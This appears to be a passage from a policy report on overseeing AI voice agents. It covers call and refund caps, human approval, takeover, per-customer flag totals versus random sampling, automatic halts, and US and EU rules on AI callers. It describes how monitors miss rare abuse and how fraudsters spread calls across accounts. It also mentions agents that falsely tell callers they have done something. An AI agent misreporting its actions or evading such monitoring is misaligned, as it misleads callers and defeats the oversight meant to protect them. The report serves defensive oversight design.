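Before an agent goes live, somebody can cap how many calls it makes, how long they last, which numbers it may call and how much money it may refund. There is plenty of time to set these limits, but nobody yet knows how callers will behave, so the first limits should be tight. They also have to be low enough to restrict the operator in practice. At OpenAI's limits of 25 to 500 simultaneous GPT-Live sessions, an operator making four-minute calls for ten hours a day could make 3,750 to 75,000 calls a day.

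Electronic markets have relied on preset limits for years because software sends orders faster than anyone can read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to run automatic checks that reject orders above set credit or capital limits before the orders reach an exchange. Similarly, a voice agent's refund cap blocks refunds above a set amount before they are issued.

A person can approve each action that is hard to undo, such as sending money or signing a contract. If 2% of the million daily calls needed a 20-second approval, reviewers would spend about 111 hours a day on them. The caller doesn't always have to wait, since the agent can end the call with "you'll get a confirmation within the hour".

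The weak point in human approval is the information the approver gets. In the freight tests, an approver who had only the logs could easily have approved deals that the truck operator never accepted. Playing the approver the last few seconds of audio, or having the agent read the terms back and wait for a clear yes, would prevent most of these mistakes.

Approvers also come to trust the machine. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the experiments on this, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and novices over-relied on automated advice, and that instructions and simple practice did not stop it. An approver who says yes 500 times in a row has probably stopped checking. One remedy is to slip in some requests that should be rejected and count how many the approver catches.

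### Taking over a call

Handing a call to a person, as Duplex did when it got stuck, works well when the caller wants something and is willing to hold. The person taking over needs perhaps 20 seconds to read what has happened so far. That is far too long for a pause between turns, but acceptable after the caller hears "I'm putting you through to a colleague".

Handing difficult calls to staff works less well as the agent improves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation does the easy work and leaves people the hardest cases, while depriving them of the practice that would prepare them. Staff who receive only furious or confused callers will need some ordinary calls as well to stay good at the job.

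Takeover does nothing against a fraudulent operator, who has no colleague waiting to rescue the victim.

### Looking at customers instead of calls

Listening to a random sample of unflagged calls is unlikely to reveal the abuse a monitor misses when such abuse is rare. In the example, only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged calls are abusive. A reviewer who listened to 1,000 unflagged calls at random would spend 50 hours and have a 5% chance of finding even one abusive call.

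Random samples are much better at measuring common faults. If agents falsely tell 2% of callers that they have done something, a sample of 500 calls will contain about ten cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a percentage point. The quality reviewer has enough time to check each sampled call, and has enough information if both the recording and the record of the agent's actions are available. But a reviewer who finds a fault often lacks the authority to make the engineers fix it.

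Totaling flags by customer reveals abuse far better than sampling individual calls does. Suppose the million calls come from 4,000 customers making 250 each, and all the abuse comes from four of them. The monitor flags about 238 calls from each abusive customer and two or three from each honest one. A person who reviewed every account with more than 25 flags would review four accounts, all of them abusive, instead of 10,940 flagged calls.

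Real cases would be messier, because a fraudster can spread calls over many accounts, and some honest customers, such as debt collectors and banks' fraud departments, will set off the monitor all day. But the gain is large enough to remain useful despite many of these complications, even though the monitor itself is no more accurate. Totals also give a person hours to think, although the calls made in those hours still go through.

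### Stopping the whole service

The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows how much damage a fast system can do before people stop it by hand. Old code on one server sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made things worse.

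Automatic halts avoid this by stopping activity before people analyze the problem. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. US stock markets now stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day.

A voice service could do the same by pausing a customer's new outgoing calls when the share of its calls that get flagged passes a set level. A person would then decide whether to resume them, and could take an hour to do so without harming anyone on a call. The person on duty at night needs the authority to keep the calls paused, even for a large customer.

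Calls are harder to halt than trades because nobody sees every call, whereas an exchange receives every order in its market. Pausing a helpline may also leave someone without help they need, while a 15-minute pause in trading a stock harms few people. A sensible design therefore stops outgoing calls and sends incoming ones to staff or a phone menu.

Regulators can take the blunter step of shutting a whole company out of US phone networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which regulates those networks, has done this by removing companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database. The National Law Review reports that, under rules in effect since February, consumers, state attorneys general and others will be able to request investigations through a dedicated reporting channel. This process takes far longer than 45 minutes, and a removed company can try to return under another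 name.

### US law on AI callers

The main US statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). In February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under it, so any call an AI voice places is a robocall, however well the agent converses. The Texas Bankers Association's *FCC rules consent required for AI use* (2024) quotes the passage in which the FCC rejects an exception for technologies "that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". Faster turn-taking therefore does not change an agent's legal position.

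A business needs the recipient's prior express consent before its agent calls them, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The call must also identify the business responsible for it, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains. The consent rule covers calls that a business makes, so it does not apply to an agent that only answers incoming calls.

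*FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes changes the FCC made this autumn to the rules for withdrawing consent, effective November 25, 2026. Callers previously had to honour a request made in any reasonable way. They may now name one method, such as a key press or voice option during the call, a reply to a text message, or a website, if they clearly disclose it. Someone who tells an agent "please stop calling me" may not have withdrawn consent if the business has named its website as the only method. This is odd, because an agent that understands speech could act on the request at once.

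Federal law does not yet appear to require an agent to say that it is an AI. The FCC (2024) proposed rules on AI-generated calls that included a disclosure requirement. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* would require disclosure on robocalls that use AI to imitate a human, but the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

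Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to loosen its rules so that political callers can use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. The group argues that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Opponents point to the 2024 robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. The petition, which includes call limits and opt-outs, was still pending on October 20 (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Political AI robocalls without consent*).

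The Truth in Caller ID Act bans displaying false caller information in order to defraud or cause harm, but recipients can still learn little about a caller from the number on their screen. In October 2025, the FCC (2025) proposed that phone companies verify callers' identities and show them to consumers. Recipients would still be unable to tell from a verified name whether the caller was a person or software.

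### EU law on AI callers

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. National authorities enforce this requirement, and the EU's AI Office enforces it for the systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

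In its full guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that an agent on a phone call should start with a spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", and repeat it as appropriate in longer calls. A tone, a watermark or the word "assistant" alone is not enough. The agent also has to disclose whom it is acting for and, if asked, that it is an AI. A company cannot avoid the notice by keeping a person on standby.

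The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, but the Commission reads this narrowly, and a human-sounding voice makes the exception less likely to apply. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. A private company that runs agents to waste fraudsters' time would presumably not qualify.

The Act's human oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which would include an agent that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, but not one that books tables. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

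When these rules apply, a person must be able to override or stop a high-risk system, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers must also be able to recognise over-reliance on the machine. These are the right conditions, but an overseer can meet all of them and still be unable to follow 50 calls at once.

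The same amendment gave providers four more months to add machine-readable marks, such as audio watermarks, to the output of generative systems already on the market. That period ended on December 2, 2026.

### Recording calls for later

Nearly everything a reviewer does after a call depends on a recording. A transcript is often not enough, because it can miss important words and leaves out the tone.

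Keeping records of calls puts the callers at risk. A million four-minute calls a day produce about 67,000 hours of audio, full of names, addresses, illnesses and voices that a thief could clone. Most callers have done nothing to justify keeping a record of them, and even among the flagged calls in the example, 9,990 of 10,940 are innocent.

US federal law allows recording if one party to the call consents, and the business can be that party, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent. In the EU, a business must have a legal basis for keeping a recording, tell the caller, and keep the recording only as long as needed. A business that has to keep records under the AI Act must still follow those privacy rules.

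A reasonable compromise is to keep every recording for a few weeks, so that callers who find an unexpected charge can complain, and then delete all but the flagged calls and a random sample. With a sample of 10,000 a day, the service would keep about 2% of calls for longer. It could also keep the record of actions, such as refunds and bookings, since that contains much less about the caller than the audio does. A few weeks will be too short for some frauds that victims discover late, but no period suits both them and people who don't want their voices kept at all.

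### The price of admitting to being a machine

"Hello, this is an AI assistant calling for Dr Lee's office, and this call is recorded" takes over six seconds to say. People decide whether to hang up in those seconds, so an honest business loses calls by giving the notice. It also has a reason to make the voice sound as human as possible. A competitor that skips the notice keeps more of its calls and also benefits from a human-sounding voice.

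That is an argument for requiring all callers to disclose AI voices, because no business wants to be the first to do so. But the public would benefit less than it might seem, because criminals will not comply and many people gave ViKing their secret even though they suspected it was an AI. If all honest callers disclose their AI voices, people may even start to assume that a voice without a notice is human.

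The stronger case for disclosure is that it helps people decide what to say. Someone who knows that an agent may mishear a number, or take an "ok" for a yes, can speak more carefully and ask for a person. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the FCC that the risk varies with the type of call. It considers many AI-voiced calls, such as appointment reminders, simply informational. For interactive AI calls and cloned voices, it asked for explicit consent in addition to the notice during the call. Stricter requirements for interactive calls seem better than treating a reminder and a sales pitch alike.

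### When several firms run one call

For example, a clinic might use an AI agent to call its patients. One firm makes the voice model, another builds the agent, and a phone company carries the call.

| Firm | EU disclosure and oversight | US calling rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | No direct disclosure duty for the model itself | None, unless it helps to place the calls |
| Agent builder | Must design the agent to identify itself as an AI | Can share the clinic's duties if closely involved in placing the calls |
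| Clinic | Must disclose deepfakes, such as a cloned voice; oversees any high-risk system | Consent, identification and opt-outs |
| Phone company | None under the AI Act if it only transmits | Must know its customers and authenticate calls |

The EU puts the main duty on the builder because the builder decides how the agent opens a call. The European Commission encourages model makers to help with identification, but Article 50 does not explicitly apply to models. Free and open-source agents must disclose that they are AI like any others, but the duty does not cover a downloadable model that someone else builds into an agent. If the clinic builds its own agent, it takes on both roles.

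US rules apply first to whoever places the call and then to the phone companies that carry it. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) lists phone companies' duties to know their customers and the companies that pass calls to them. These rules are the most likely to hinder fraudsters, because they won't ask for consent to call but still need a phone line.

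Neither system assigns duties according to what each firm can see. The model maker may process speech from thousands of customers and could spot the same fraudulent script in many accounts, yet it has the fewest duties towards the person being called. The phone company sees the phone numbers and call volume but not the words, and the clinic hears the complaints, usually days later.

Contracts can fill some of the gap by specifying who watches the totals, who may pause the agent, how fast the others must respond, and who keeps the recordings. Otherwise, each firm can reasonably assume that another one is watching. If the operator is the criminal, no contract will help, and only the model maker and the phone company can stop the calls, or only the phone company if the operator is using a downloaded model.
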